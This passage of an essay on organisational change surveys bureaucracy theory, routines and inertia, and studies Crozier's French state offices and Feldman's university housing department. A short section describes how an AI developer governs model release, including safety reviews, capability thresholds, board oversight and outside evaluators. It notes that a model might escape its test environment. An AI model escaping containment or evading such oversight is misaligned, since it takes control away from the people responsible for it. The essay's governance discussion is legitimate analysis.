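# Insiders and outsiders in bureaucratic change, from state offices to AI developers

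## What bureaucracies, routines and outsiders are

Sociologists and management researchers who study organisational change ask how offices, hospitals, armies and companies come to work differently, why they so often don't, and who can bring a change about. Suppose an engineer sees that a practice at her company is dangerous. She knows the work, and she may be able to persuade her colleagues and managers to give the practice up. But those managers decide her pay and promotion, and some of them may owe their position to the practice. If she fails, the change may have to wait for someone they can neither promote nor dismiss, such as a judge, a regulator or a journalist. Researchers have found versions of her problem in French state offices, an American university, the US Navy, surgical training and NASA. It now arises at the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), which employ people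 to find out whether their own products are dangerous.

### Rules and what they do to officials

Most large workplaces are bureaucracies. In sociology, the word means an organisation that people run by written rules, fixed offices and a hierarchy, though in everyday speech it is an insult. A private company can be a bureaucracy as easily as a ministry. The classic description comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920). His *Bureaucracy* starts with fixed areas of responsibility, generally defined by laws or administrative regulations, and describes higher offices supervising lower ones. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) adds that staff in this model are professional, disciplined, impersonal in their dealings and appointed on merit. Weber meant all this as an "ideal type", a deliberately pure model that researchers can compare with real offices.

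The rules bind the engineer's manager as well as the engineer, so they protect her from the manager's whims. They also make everyone's behaviour predictable, so people who dislike each other can still work together.

The American sociologist Robert Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, described the drawbacks of the same arrangement. He argued that an effective bureaucracy needs reliable behaviour, and therefore officials who are strictly devoted to its regulations. These officials gradually come to treat the rules as absolutes and lose sight of their purposes, so that following the rules becomes an end in itself. Merton called this the displacement of goals. The officials then adapt badly to circumstances the rules were not written for. As a result, the habits that make the office efficient in general make it inefficient in particular cases.

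Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years' continuous residence. Officials ruled that the Antarctic voyage had broken his residence, although he had travelled on a ship under the American flag, as a member of an American expedition, to a region that the United States had a claim to. They explained that treating the expedition's base as American soil would trespass on international questions outside their authority. Merton described a fairly precise mechanism for such behaviour, but he did not count cases, and one anecdote cannot show how common it is.

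The mechanism matters for the engineer because Merton tied it to careers. Promotion by seniority, pensions and regular pay rises all reward conformity, and officials adapt their thoughts as well as their actions to the prospect of these rewards. Merton doubted that people who still find the rules meaningful often fully understand how badly the rules are working. On this account, an insider may not see the danger at all, even if nobody has threatened her. But Merton also gave a reason to doubt the outsider. He argued that officials take pride in their craft and most resist changes they feel others are imposing on them. He thought this pride was perhaps more important than self-interest, whereas Michel Crozier, the French sociologist of state offices, put the struggle for power first.

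### Routines as know-how and as truces

Much of what people do at work is not written in any rulebook. A routine is a recognisable, repeated pattern of action that several people carry out together, each depending on the others. In hiring, for example, one person writes the advertisement, another sifts the applications, a panel interviews and a manager signs the offer. *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, by Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, traces how researchers became interested in such patterns. James March and Herbert Simon described them in 1958 as fixed responses to a known stimulus, which spare people the effort of searching for an answer and choosing among several. Richard Cyert and March added in 1963 that stable standard operating procedures let a firm make decisions despite uncertainty. Routines also affect safety, because people who have a standard response to a warning sign do not investigate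 it afresh.

*An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), by the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, compares routines to genes because a firm's routines help determine whether it survives. It also argues that routines store a firm's knowledge. Firms "remember by doing", so the skill exists in people repeatedly performing the routine together, and no manual contains all of it. This favours insiders, because a person who has never taken part in a routine may not know what it accomplishes, and an outsider who orders it abolished can destroy know-how that nobody had written down.

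Nelson and Winter also describe a routine as a truce. People in a firm want different things, and a settled way of working keeps them from constantly fighting over those differences. Suppose a purchase needs signatures from engineering, finance and the legal department. The requirement may come from an old dispute over who controls spending, and anyone who proposes dropping a signature reopens that dispute, however sensible her reasons. So an engineer who attacks a dangerous practice may face opposition from colleagues who have no opinion about the danger but want to keep the truce. Routines are less rigid than this suggests, and Martha Feldman, who co-wrote the chapter, found that they can themselves be a source of change. Still, the truce explains how a practice can survive when hardly anyone would defend it on its merits.

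In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman moved the argument from the single firm to whole populations of organisations. They argued that customers, lenders and members prefer an organisation that delivers consistent quality and can give an orderly account of how it reached its decisions. Staff can manage both only by repeating the same roles and procedures every day, and whatever makes this repetition easy also makes change hard. Unreliable organisations close, so the survivors are mostly inert, although nobody wanted inertia for its own sake. Hannan and Freeman therefore treated inertia as a result of selection, not as an assumption. They also allowed that it varies within an organisation, since the goals and the form of authority resist change far more than peripheral arrangements do.

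Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) later put this claim in mathematical form. In *The evolution of inertia*, they proved that the median level of inertia rises over time in a closed population, one that no newcomers join. Selection favours inertia more strongly when organisations are more intricate and when it is harder to see how their parts fit together. These theorems depend on their assumptions, and selection requires organisations that can fail. A navy or a ministry rarely closes because it was slow to change, so careers and truces must explain more of the inertia there. Where firms do fail, the theory suggests that practice can change without anyone reforming an existing firm, as new firms with different practices replace old ones.

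### Insiders, outsiders and what each can change

An insider is someone who works for an organisation and depends on its leaders for pay, promotion and continued employment. An outsider is a person or body whose position does not depend on those leaders, such as a regulator, court, commission of inquiry, journalist or independent tester. The difference is a matter of degree, and many of the people who matter most fall somewhere in between.

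An auditor works for a separate firm and has her own professional duties, but the company she audits pays her fee and may be able to hire someone else next time. When a regulator posts an inspector to a power plant for two years, the plant's managers cannot dismiss her, because the regulator decides on her career. But she works beside the plant's staff every day and learns much of what she knows from them.

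Members of a company's board can usually remove the chief executive, which no employee can do, and they often earn their living elsewhere. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a board committee for safety and security. When the company turned it into an independent oversight committee, Zico Kolter, the head of a department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the company's leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. The committee is thus independent of the company in matters of employment but depends on it, at least in part, for information. It therefore helps to know both who can end a person's position and who decides what that person gets to see when placing them on the scale.

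Merton's essay shows how much the second point can matter. Officials who feel slighted by a newly elected chief may withhold details from him, so that he makes mistakes and takes the blame. If he tries to dominate them, they may bring him more documents than he can sign, let alone read. He has formal authority over them but little power to use it. Being outside an organisation also doesn't make someone a reformer. *The Limits of Organizational Change* points out that groups outside an organisation, as well as inside it, organise resistance to proposals for change.

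In 1996, Royston Greenwood and C. R. Hinings separated convergent change, which adjusts things within an organisation's existing way of working, from radical change, which replaces that way of working with another. An accounting partnership that buys new billing software changes convergently. If the partners stop deciding matters together and hand control to professional managers, the change is radical, even if it takes decades. Greenwood and Hinings were responding to a weakness in institutional theory, which explains organisations by the expectations of the society around them. The theory was good at explaining why organisations stay alike but, as Pratt puts it in *A Review of the Institutional Change Literature*, had "great difficulty" explaining how they change. Greenwood and Hinings tried to fix this by connecting pressures from outside an organisation with the vested interests and politics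 within it.

Daniel Griffiths, an American theorist of school administration, had offered a simpler proposition in the 1960s. He held that an organisation changing in response to insiders mostly clarifies its existing rules and internal procedures, while one changing in response to outsiders acquires new rules and procedures, and possibly a different purpose or direction. In the later vocabulary, insiders bring convergent change and outsiders make radical change possible. Griffiths thought that administrators already worked on this principle when they called in consultants, evaluation teams or citizens' committees.

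That last observation is a problem for the proposition. If administrators bring in outsiders after deciding on drastic change, outsiders and drastic change will appear together even if the outsiders cause none of it. A fair test has to establish who wanted the change first and whether the insiders could have made it alone.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, introduced the idea of decoupling, in which an organisation adopts a policy on paper while daily work goes on as before. Organisations need the approval of governments, professions and the public, so they set up the programmes and departments that these groups expect, some of which fit the actual work badly. Close inspection would expose the mismatch, so managers inspect little, leave the work to professionals and keep the goals vague. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure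 rates, and schools play down measures of achievement.

Outsiders often go along with this. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments tend to take credentials and categories at face value, because inspection is more trouble and less certain. Meyer and Rowan also noted that American federal authorities evaluated welfare programmes run by state, local and private bodies, but usually not those wholly under their own control. Their article is theoretical and ends by proposing studies that might test its claims. They did not regard decoupling as fraud, and thought the show of good faith could even draw out people's best work. But decoupling seriously complicates Griffiths's proposition, because an outsider may bring a new rule, as he predicted, without changing what anyone does. The cases, from the French offices to the AI developers, will test whether outsiders change the rules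 and whether they change the work done under them.

### How an AI developer releases a model

An AI model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the development and release of a model into three stages. Researchers first train and test the model in closed computer environments, then employees use it for practical work, and finally customers get it. A safety review comes before each move to the next stage. The early reviews matter because a model can do harm inside the company or escape its test environment long before its release.

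Staff test the model for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as finding unknown security flaws in well-protected software. They compare the results with the company's safety framework, a published set of rules linking what a model can do to the safeguards it needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At "Critical" capability, this duty begins during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of September 2026, placed a model at the Critical level for the first time, because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. A company can also change its rules. A month earlier, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds.

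The decision then passes up to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal safety leaders that reviews the safeguards and can recommend release, further tests or stronger protection. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its guidance "goes to OpenAI Leadership for final decisions", and leadership may reject it. The first version of the framework, quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, gave the board the right to reverse leadership's decisions. The later version refers to "oversight" by the board's safety committee. The people who know most about the tests therefore only advise, while the executives can stop a release and the board can overrule them.

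When the model comes out, the developer publishes a system card, which reports the tests and the known risks. Third-party evaluators, such as the research group METR, may also test the model or review the company's safety claims, usually by invitation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to examine Astra's skill in cyberattack before releasing it. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, such evaluations are additional evidence for the company's own judgement of whether a risk is acceptable. An evaluator who disagrees with that judgement can tell the company or, if the terms of access allow it, say so in public, but she can't hold the model back unless the law gives her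 that power.

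## French state offices that changed only in crisis

In the 1950s the sociologist Michel Crozier (1922–2013) interviewed the staff of two French state organisations. Employees in both complained about how their organisation worked but opposed most proposals to change it. In *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon*, published in French in 1963 and in English in 1964, he argued that the rules people complained about also protected them from one another, so hardly anyone inside had a reason to loosen them. In his account, such an organisation stays the same for years while its problems grow, until a crisis in which someone at the top changes all of it at once.

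### The Clerical Agency and the Industrial Monopoly

Crozier concealed the names of both organisations. Musselin (2024), in *Michel Crozier*, identifies the "Clerical Agency" as the Paris centre that processed postal cheques, which he began to study in 1954, and the "Industrial Monopoly" as the state's tobacco factories, which he studied from 1956. Crozier relied mainly on interviews with people at every level, because he believed that even the most junior employee keeps some freedom in how she responds to the rules. In an introduction he added ten years after he began writing the book (also in the Portuguese edition, *O Fenômeno Burocrático*), he compared his method to a detective story told backwards. He wanted to find people's reasons for what they did, and thought it useless to look for culprits.

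The Clerical Agency employed 4,500 people in Paris, most of them women, to carry out simple financial transactions for the public. Most employees worked in teams of four. Each team served its own customers and had to finish their orders the same day, so the number of orders set the pace and supervisors had few decisions to make. The ministry above the Agency issued general rules for all the branches in France.

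The service was quick and reliable, but the number of transactions grew by about 10% a year and hiring always lagged behind. Managers kept up by pressing employees harder. Morale suffered and people resigned, leaving less experienced teams with a heavier load, so managers pressed harder still. Employees had been there for three and a half years on average. When Crozier asked employees how to improve their situation, more than two-thirds brought up the workload unprompted, and only a third mentioned pay. The Paris branch was less productive than the smaller provincial ones, which had more experienced staff.

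The Industrial Monopoly had thirty factories, with about 10,000 workers and more than 2,000 other staff. It had no competitors, and another state administration sold its product. The state's income depended far more on the tax on the product than on the cost of making it, so nobody pressed the factories hard to cut costs. Crozier treated this as a natural experiment because, with little outside disturbance, he could see how relations among the staff shape an organisation. He studied three factories in and around Paris closely, interviewing a sample of the production workers, half of the maintenance workers and all the foremen. He then made a lighter study of about two-thirds of the thirty.

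The head office in Paris set the production targets for every factory. The law reserved four-fifths of the production jobs for people such as war widows and disabled soldiers. When a post became free, it went to the most senior volunteer, and if nobody volunteered, the foreman had to move the most junior person in the workshop into it. A factory director therefore could not choose his workers or put them where he thought they would be most useful. He also could not dismiss them.

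### Power over a broken machine

Musselin traces Crozier's idea of power to the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who saw power as a relationship in which one person can get another to behave as she wishes. Crozier added that a person gains this power by controlling something uncertain that others need to do their work, and by being unpredictable in how she deals with it. Others have no need to bargain with her if a rule fixes exactly when and how she will act, but they have to stay on good terms with her if no rule can do so and nobody can replace her.

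The rules in the Monopoly's workshops had removed nearly every uncertainty except when a machine would break down and how long the repair would take. Each workshop had about a dozen maintenance workers. According to a Université Paris-Saclay teaching case based on Crozier's study, each of them was solely responsible for three machines.

Kuty (1997), in *L'analyse stratégique crozérienne et la nouvelle approche des intérêts*, describes how much production workers depended on the men who repaired the machines. A production worker lost pay if her output fell below 85% of the target, even when a breakdown was the cause. The rules specified who made the repairs but could not specify how quickly or how well. Her pay therefore depended on a man who was not her superior. Her foreman could do nothing about it, and he had no right to make the repair himself, even if he knew how.

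To keep things this way, the maintenance workers hid the plans of the machines and taught one another the trade on the job, so that nobody else could learn it. They also led the trade union. Three-quarters of the production workers said that they got on well with their own maintenance man, but fewer had a good opinion of maintenance workers in general. Kuty reads the difference as a sign of hostility that the women found hard to express about a man they needed. The hostility between maintenance workers and foremen was open. Half of the maintenance workers judged the foremen very harshly and saw little use for them. Yet a third of the foremen declined to answer a question about the maintenance workers' competence.

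One foreman challenged the maintenance workers. He had joined the Monopoly a few weeks earlier, after a long career in private industry, and understood machines well. When an important installation stopped, the maintenance worker removed a few parts and announced that the fault was serious and production would have to stop. The foreman quarrelled with him, worked on the machine himself and found a smaller fault, which he blamed on neglected maintenance. He demanded an exemplary punishment. The technical engineer, who was in charge of maintenance, told him that foremen were not competent in technical matters. The director thanked him for his zeal but advised him to drop the matter because there was too little evidence. The foreman soon left the Monopoly.

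The director later told Crozier why he had thought this the only rational decision. If he punished the man, all the maintenance workers would strike with the technical engineer's support and paralyse the factory. The head office would then probably abandon him, since it would not want to fight the unions over such a small and doubtful case. This is a single account from a director who had a decision to justify. But if he judged the situation correctly, the foreman's technical knowledge could not have helped, because the only person with the authority to act needed the cooperation of the people the foreman was accusing.

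### How failure produces more rules

*The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, the book's main theoretical chapter, explains how such situations last. Crozier found four elements in both organisations, and each reinforces the others.

He began with impersonal rules, which prescribe both how each person does her job and how her career proceeds. In most of the French civil service below the top, people moved from one category to another by competitive examination and advanced within a category by seniority. A superior who can neither reward nor punish has little hold over his subordinates. They have little to bargain with, because the rules also fix what they must do. Each side gives up initiative and gains independence from the other. But the rules never cover everything. French civil servants sometimes protested by following every regulation to the letter, which was enough to bring an office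 to a halt.

Someone still has to decide the cases that the rules leave open. If a local manager decided them, she would have personal power over the people around her, and they would suspect her of favouritism. The decisions are therefore centralised, moving up to people too far away for anyone affected to put pressure on them. But these people don't know the problem at first hand, and the local managers who do cannot act on it.

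The ranks also become isolated from one another. Since nobody can gain a promotion by winning over a superior, people have little reason to form alliances outside their own rank. They depend on their equals, who can press them hard to conform. Crozier found signs of this pressure when he asked 129 production workers about the output targets. While 46% said they reached the targets easily themselves, only 30% thought most of their colleagues did. Among the foremen, 67% thought the workers reached them easily. Crozier argued that workers found it difficult to misstate their own results, and that their answers about colleagues expressed the hostility towards the targets that the group expected.

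Crozier argued that Merton's displacement of goals was also a tactic, because a group that treats its own small task as an end in itself can bargain better with other groups.

Finally, people gain unofficial power by controlling whatever remains uncertain, as happened with the broken machines. Detailed rules for everyone else's work thus made the experts stronger, because the fewer uncertainties are left, the more power each one gives the people who control it. At the top of the factories, the technical engineers held the same advantage over the deputy directors, who were officially their superiors.

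When something goes wrong and customers complain, the head office hears of it late and at second hand. It could let local managers handle the problem as they see fit, but the staff would fear favouritism, so it writes a more detailed rule or takes over the decision itself. The employees who deal with customers use the trouble to argue for more protection for their own group, not more freedom. Other groups resent the experts' privileges and demand equal treatment, which requires more rules. Because each failure strengthens the arrangement that caused it, Crozier defined a bureaucratic organisation as one "that cannot correct its behavior by learning from its errors".

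Crozier tested the idea on the Clerical Agency by imagining that the ministry gave the section heads, who complained that they had no freedom, some of the powers of the division heads above them. The division heads would object to losing prestige that they enjoyed without risk. The section heads would have to compete with one another and could no longer blame their superiors for unpopular decisions. The employees wanted quicker and more sensible decisions, but they would be afraid of having a powerful boss so close by. One long-serving employee, who was very critical of the administration, told Crozier that she did not want another job because she would be afraid of being at the mercy of a boss. The ministry never tried this reform, so the reactions are Crozier's predictions, but he based them on what people had told him about their superiors.

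### Change from the top, all at once

Staff in a more flexible organisation can adjust their work as soon as they notice a problem. In the organisations Crozier described, junior staff are not allowed to, and their superiors learn of problems late and hesitate to change rules that so many people rely on. The superiors act only when a problem has become too serious to ignore, so long calm periods alternate with short crises. When they do act, they change the whole organisation, including offices that never had the problem, because an exception for some would look like a privilege. This often removes the local arrangements that people had made around the old rules, leaving the organisation more centralised than before.

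During a crisis, personal authority may temporarily replace the rules. At the Clerical Agency, this happened on a small scale every busy season. Supervisors who normally spent much of their time on their own paperwork had to make decisions, and the employees had to obey them. When the rush ended, the routine returned. Crozier thought these episodes sustained the employees' fear of direct authority, and with it their attachment to impersonal rules.

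Wars and political upheavals made larger changes possible. After the Liberation of France in 1944, the Agency reorganised its staff and moved many people into a higher category without the usual examination. It had allowed no such exceptions since.

Crises also create a demand for reformers with personal authority, the opposite of Merton's timid official. Crozier compared them to Solon, the lawgiver of ancient Athens, and described them as putting everyone back in his proper place and improving the existing order without introducing new ways of doing things. The prefect, the appointed governor of a French administrative area, was the nearest thing to a permanent reformer and was allowed to use his discretion. The middle-ranking officials around him were cautious and submissive, while the junior ones enforced the rules strictly and resented him for breaking them. Crozier argued that the prefect's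 freedom depended on their strictness, because people most value a man who can make exceptions when nobody else can.

The directors of the Monopoly hoped for this role, but few got it. According to Kuty, those who managed to modernise their factory were happy in their work. Others insisted, against the evidence, that they were responsible for everything that happened in it, or said they were useless and put their energy into teaching or writing books.

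The older French ministries tried to obtain reformers without waiting for a crisis by relying on the *Grands Corps*, small elite bodies of senior civil servants such as the finance inspectorate. A member of a corps was recruited and trained separately from the staff of the services he was sent to reform, and had a separate career, so they could not put pressure on him. His prestige and impartiality made his orders easier to accept, and he kept the service's own rules as far as he could. Crozier considered the arrangement cumbersome and suspected that it made the highest levels of the political system less stable. He noted that little had been written about how the corps had turned from keeping the administration uniform to reforming it, and his own chapter describes their work in general terms without following any one reform from start to finish.

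### Crisis or outsiders

This account combines two possible explanations of change, that a crisis suspends the usual bargaining and that the reformer does not depend on the people he is reforming. The Clerical Agency offers a partial test, since the ministry was trying to reform it while Crozier was there and there was no great crisis. The official in charge came from the ministry and had no ties to the Paris branch. He planned to combine four sections into one unit, which would share auxiliary work and keep some staff in reserve for busy periods. Crozier found the plan technically sensible, but the lower managers and the unions opposed it, as did most of the employees, though less strongly. The first attempt failed. A second, two years later, went no better, and five years after the first attempt nothing had been settled.

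Crozier blamed this partly on the official's aloofness, which followed from the ministry's principle that the people at headquarters think and the rest carry out their orders. His aloofness irritated the managers who had to make the new unit work. The official's independence protected his career from the people he was reforming, but he still needed them to carry out the reform.

The Monopoly's directors were in a similar position. They were graduates of the École Polytechnique, the elite engineering school, and Kuty describes them as members of a grand corps. Their training and rank set them apart from the workers, but a director could not punish a maintenance man.

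Outsiders therefore achieved little without a crisis in these cases. The busy seasons at the Agency suggest that crises also achieved little without outsiders, since the supervisors used their temporary authority to get through the work and then gave it up. But everyone expects a busy season to end, so it is a weak test of what a war or a political upheaval could do.

Crozier's argument is also partly circular. He wrote that change does not come until there is a crisis, but also that people experience change as a crisis because it comes late, affects everyone and meets so much resistance. If change produces some of the turmoil, finding the two together does not show that the turmoil came first. Establishing which came first would require evidence over many years, including crises that changed nothing and changes that happened quietly. Crozier's interviews took place over a few years and reveal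 much more about how a routine persists than about how it ends. He acknowledged that researchers may have to settle for fragile hypotheses when explaining why such systems arise and survive.

The members of the *Grands Corps* can be counted as outsiders to the offices they reformed, because they did not depend on the heads of those offices. But they worked for the same state and had good reason to think its general way of working sound, which may explain why their reforms tended to preserve the existing rules. This tendency counts against Griffiths's proposition that outsiders bring new rules and perhaps a new purpose. In Crozier's account, a reformer from above may quickly rearrange an entire organisation and leave it more impersonal and more centralised, which in Greenwood and Hinings's terms is convergent change.

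A reform adopted in 1961 went further. For a hundred years, with two exceptions, only Polytechnique graduates had been able to join the corps that ran the Monopoly's factories, and the reform was to end this. Crozier mentioned it in a footnote but did not say who had pressed for it.

### How French the pattern is

Crozier warned that the "specifically French nature" of his data limited his model. He thought the French were unusually afraid of depending on another person face to face, and that this fear drove them towards impersonal rules. In Russia, he suggested, people accepted authority submissively but resisted it passively, so superiors added one layer of control after another. He found that cultures differed most strikingly in how their organisations deal with change. The alternation of calm and crisis, and the elite corps that was supposed to prevent it, are therefore the parts of his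 theory to apply most cautiously elsewhere.

In his later introduction, Crozier admitted that he could have explained the same facts reasonably well without referring to French culture, and he called the cultural part of the book an interpretive essay. Musselin emphasises the other side of his thinking, in which people avoid confrontation because of the system they work in rather than their psychology. If she is right, the same rules would produce the same avoidance in another country. Evidence from two French organisations cannot show which explanation is correct, and one of the organisations was chosen because it was so well protected from outside pressure.

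His account of power does not depend much on either explanation. It requires only that some people control something others need and cannot get elsewhere, which can happen in any national culture and in private firms as well as public offices.

Crozier also wanted his research to help the organisations he studied change. He sent his final report on the tobacco factories to their senior management, who strongly disapproved of it. As a researcher he did not depend on them, but he had no authority over them and could only inform them.

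By the time he wrote the later introduction, Crozier believed that members of an organisation could make it less bureaucratic. They would have to acknowledge their power over one another and negotiate about it openly, so that sharing information became worthwhile for them. He did not expect them to enjoy this. When the American insurance company Prudential gave its employees more say in decisions, relations within their work groups became seriously strained. In an unpublished comparison of forty groups in six insurance companies, Crozier also found that people in self-managing groups had trouble getting along.

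## A university housing office that changed its own routines

Crozier's offices changed only in a crisis, but the staff of a student housing department at a large American state university changed most of their main routines within four ordinary years. Feldman (2000) describes these changes in *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change*. She had gone there to study what keeps routines stable, and she chose ones that happened once a year and involved many people because she thought these were the least likely to change. Her study is strong evidence that insiders can change how they work without a crisis or an order from outside.

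### Four years in the residence halls

The department housed about 10,000 single students and 4,000 family members. Its staff listed five yearly routines for Feldman: budgeting for the buildings, hiring student staff, training them, moving students in and closing the halls at the end of the year. After twenty interviews across the department, she concentrated on Residential Life, the only unit that took part in all five. It kept order in the halls and tried to build communities there. She spent about 1,750 hours observing, taking part and talking to people, and she shadowed four supervisors and three of their subordinates. In the last year she also collected 10,000 electronic messages, taught a class connected with hiring and joined in budget discussions.

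An associate director and three assistant directors ran Residential Life from the centre. Below them, building directors usually ran one hall each, and about 350 students lived in the halls as resident staff. The building directors saw themselves as educators who helped students learn to live away from their parents, so they disliked how the department charged for damaged rooms. Student staff often inspected the rooms after everyone had left. The parents then paid without fuss, often through the father's secretary, and the student who had done the damage never had to discuss it.

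One building director drew up an inventory of each room and its condition, which residents and staff filled in at the start of the year and reviewed before the residents left. This took more people than the old inspection and more appointments during final exams, so efficiency cannot explain why it spread. Other directors began copying it in the second year of Feldman's study, and all of them were using it by the end of the fourth. Feldman mentions no instruction from above.

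Moving students in was a harder problem, because no single hall could redirect the traffic. Ten thousand students arrived at a dozen halls over three days, and each hall managed its own arrivals as best it could until a central administrator took over. The administrator arranged with the city police to make the streets outside the halls one-way and partly close them. Families had thirty minutes to unload, with help from students, and then parked elsewhere. Staff then dealt with smaller obstructions, such as the vendors who sold carpet remnants in the lobbies, whom they moved to a separate site.

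Later, the university's athletic department scheduled a home football game for the Saturday when students normally began to arrive, without telling the housing staff. The staff had to move the arrivals earlier and find activities to fill the days before classes. After her formal study had ended, Feldman learned that the athletic director was serving ice cream to the arriving students.

### One application and one offer

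Students who wanted to join the resident staff used to apply separately to every hall. Each hall screened and interviewed its own applicants, and one student might receive several offers and several rejections. Nearly everyone involved thought this wasteful. A central administrator redesigned the routine, using many of the building directors' ideas. Applicants now went to an information meeting, visited three halls, ranked them and attended two classes, where resident staff scored them during group exercises. Those who scored high enough had interviews in the halls they preferred. Administrators limited the length of the interviews and the types of questions. The building directors then met to compare lists and decide which hall would get each applicant, so each successful applicant received a single offer.

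Almost all the building directors had supported the reform, but they began to object when they saw whom it selected. The scoring rewarded the same qualities in everyone, such as maturity and the ability to communicate, so the new staff were more alike. This pleased the central administrators, who could now train any of them as specialists. The administrators set up groups with one member from each hall, and each group studied a problem such as eating disorders or alcohol abuse with an expert. The building directors wanted mixed teams whose members could relate to different kinds of residents. Early in the study, one hall had hired a student known for his partying, partly because he would get on with residents whom other staff did not relate to well.

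Two cases of suspected bulimia show what the directors lost. Before the specialist groups existed, a building director who heard about vomiting in the public toilets held meetings, gave her staff information and planned with them how to support each other and the residents. In the later case, a staff member told the hall's specialist in eating disorders, who consulted the outside expert and urged the resident to get medical care. The building director found out only at the end of the year, when the resident would not move out. He felt he was "acting like an aggrieved landlord" when he should have been an educator. Neighbours had become hostile, and he had missed the chance to calm them. Neither approach visibly helped the person who was ill, so the cases don't show which system was better for residents, but they do show that a change in hiring could affect how much a manager knew about a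 building.

The reform also failed to save the building directors time, which had been one of its aims. They started to bypass the official process to hire more varied staff.

All four routines that Feldman described in detail changed. She left out the fifth, budgeting, because explaining how it "did and did not change" would have taken too much space. Budgeting may therefore have been the most stable of the five, but readers know the least about it.

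### How one round changes the next

Feldman explained these changes by how people responded to the results of the previous round. If a routine failed to do what they intended, or caused a new problem, they repaired it, and after a successful repair they might leave it alone. Sometimes a result gave them a new possibility, and Feldman called acting on it expanding. The uniform staff, for example, made it much easier to create the specialist groups. Sometimes the routine did what people had planned but still fell short of their ideals, so they kept trying to improve it, which she called striving. Striving can go on indefinitely because each improvement raises the standard. The carpet sellers, for example, would not have seemed worth dealing with while cars jammed the streets.

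This differs from trial and error, which stops once people find something that works. It also doesn't require people to agree. The administrators and the building directors judged the same new staff by different ideals, so the administrators built the specialist groups while the directors looked for ways around the screening.

The same reasoning can explain why a routine stays as it is. In *A performative perspective on stability and change in organizational routines*, Feldman (2003) argued that people who ignore a request to change may have thought carefully about it. They judge whether the change makes sense using what they know about how their organisation works, which they learn partly by watching their supervisors. Suppose a manager asks her staff to plan their spending three years ahead but keeps giving money to whoever asked last. Her staff can reasonably conclude that the plans don't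 matter and carry on as before, which confirms for everyone else that the organisation works this way.

### The pattern and the performance

Feldman then developed a more general theory with Brian Pentland, who had found regular patterns in the seemingly irregular work of a software call centre. In their 2003 paper, *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change*, they adapted two terms from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. The ostensive aspect of a routine is the general pattern as people understand it. For example, at the housing department, students applied, staff screened and interviewed them, and the successful ones got offers. The performative aspect is what particular people do at a particular time and place, such as one director interviewing one applicant on a Tuesday afternoon.

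People use the general pattern to guide their actions and to explain them to others. Their actions also maintain the pattern, and can change it if enough people repeat the same departure from it. The hiring routine kept its general steps, but people changed how they carried out nearly every one, so an observer who looked only at the steps would have missed the change.

The theory started a field called routine dynamics, which studies how recognisable patterns of action emerge, persist and change, according to the handbook by Feldman and colleagues. Researchers have not agreed on what "ostensive" means, and *Theoretical Developments of the Ostensive Aspect in Routine Dynamics* (Matsubayashi, 2025) traces the confusion through two decades of Feldman's and Pentland's work. Some readers took the ostensive aspect to be the written rules. Pentland and Feldman rejected this in 2005 with the example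 of a poster at a car dealership declaring that the customer is always right. A mechanic laughed about it as something the management had put up. The ostensive aspect lies in the mechanic's own understanding of how the work is done, and the poster is only an object.

In 2012 they and two colleagues ran a computer simulation that represented the ostensive aspect as a history of past actions. In 2016 Feldman replaced the ostensive aspect with "patterning", or creating patterns through action. In Matsubayashi's view, this amounted to abandoning the 2003 definition. The claim that the two aspects drive change by acting on each other is hard to test if one researcher records beliefs and another records past actions, but Feldman's observations at the university do not depend on any of these definitions.

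### Rules that survive being broken

In *Ever-Changing Routines?* (2014), the German management scholars Geiger and Schröder argued that the theory leaves out what makes a routine belong to an organisation. In their view, it gives too much weight to the individuals who carry out a routine and too little to the rules behind it. A rule expresses what the organisation expects, and it stays in force when someone breaks it. Managers can punish the person, change the rule or overlook the breach. Small breaches that nobody notices can gradually change how everyone reads the rule, and by the time people see the change, it may be too late to reverse it. A new way of acting does not simply become the new routine in any of these cases.

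They also objected that small variations need not add up to a major change. A person may start brushing her teeth on the left one day and on the right the next, and still follow the same routine.

Feldman, Pentland and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond Routines as Things*, accept much of this last point. They distinguish variation from change, and note that people often have to vary their actions to keep a pattern the same. In their view, a routine that looks stable is only "stable for now", because people have to keep working to reproduce it. This answers the charge that the theory has no room for stability, but leaves open how much stability to expect and when a variation will last.

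Some of the studies they introduce begin to address this. Kremser and Schreyögg found that routines at an industrial photo processor fitted together so closely around the existing technology that the firm struggled to add routines based on a new one. Bucher and Langley followed the creation of a new surgical routine and emphasised that staff needed separate spaces to reflect and experiment, because their existing routine kept reinforcing itself.

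The housing department's experience partly supports Geiger and Schröder's argument. Central administrators changed the hiring routine by making new rules, and Feldman did not report that anyone changed those rules when building directors bypassed them. Geiger and Schröder borrow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's term "useable illegality" for breaches that an organisation tolerates because they help people do their work, and the directors' evasions may have been of this kind. The toothbrush comparison is less convincing here because the hiring reform changed who chose the staff and whom the staff turned to for help, which is much more than a variation in how people carried out the same task.

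### Who could change what

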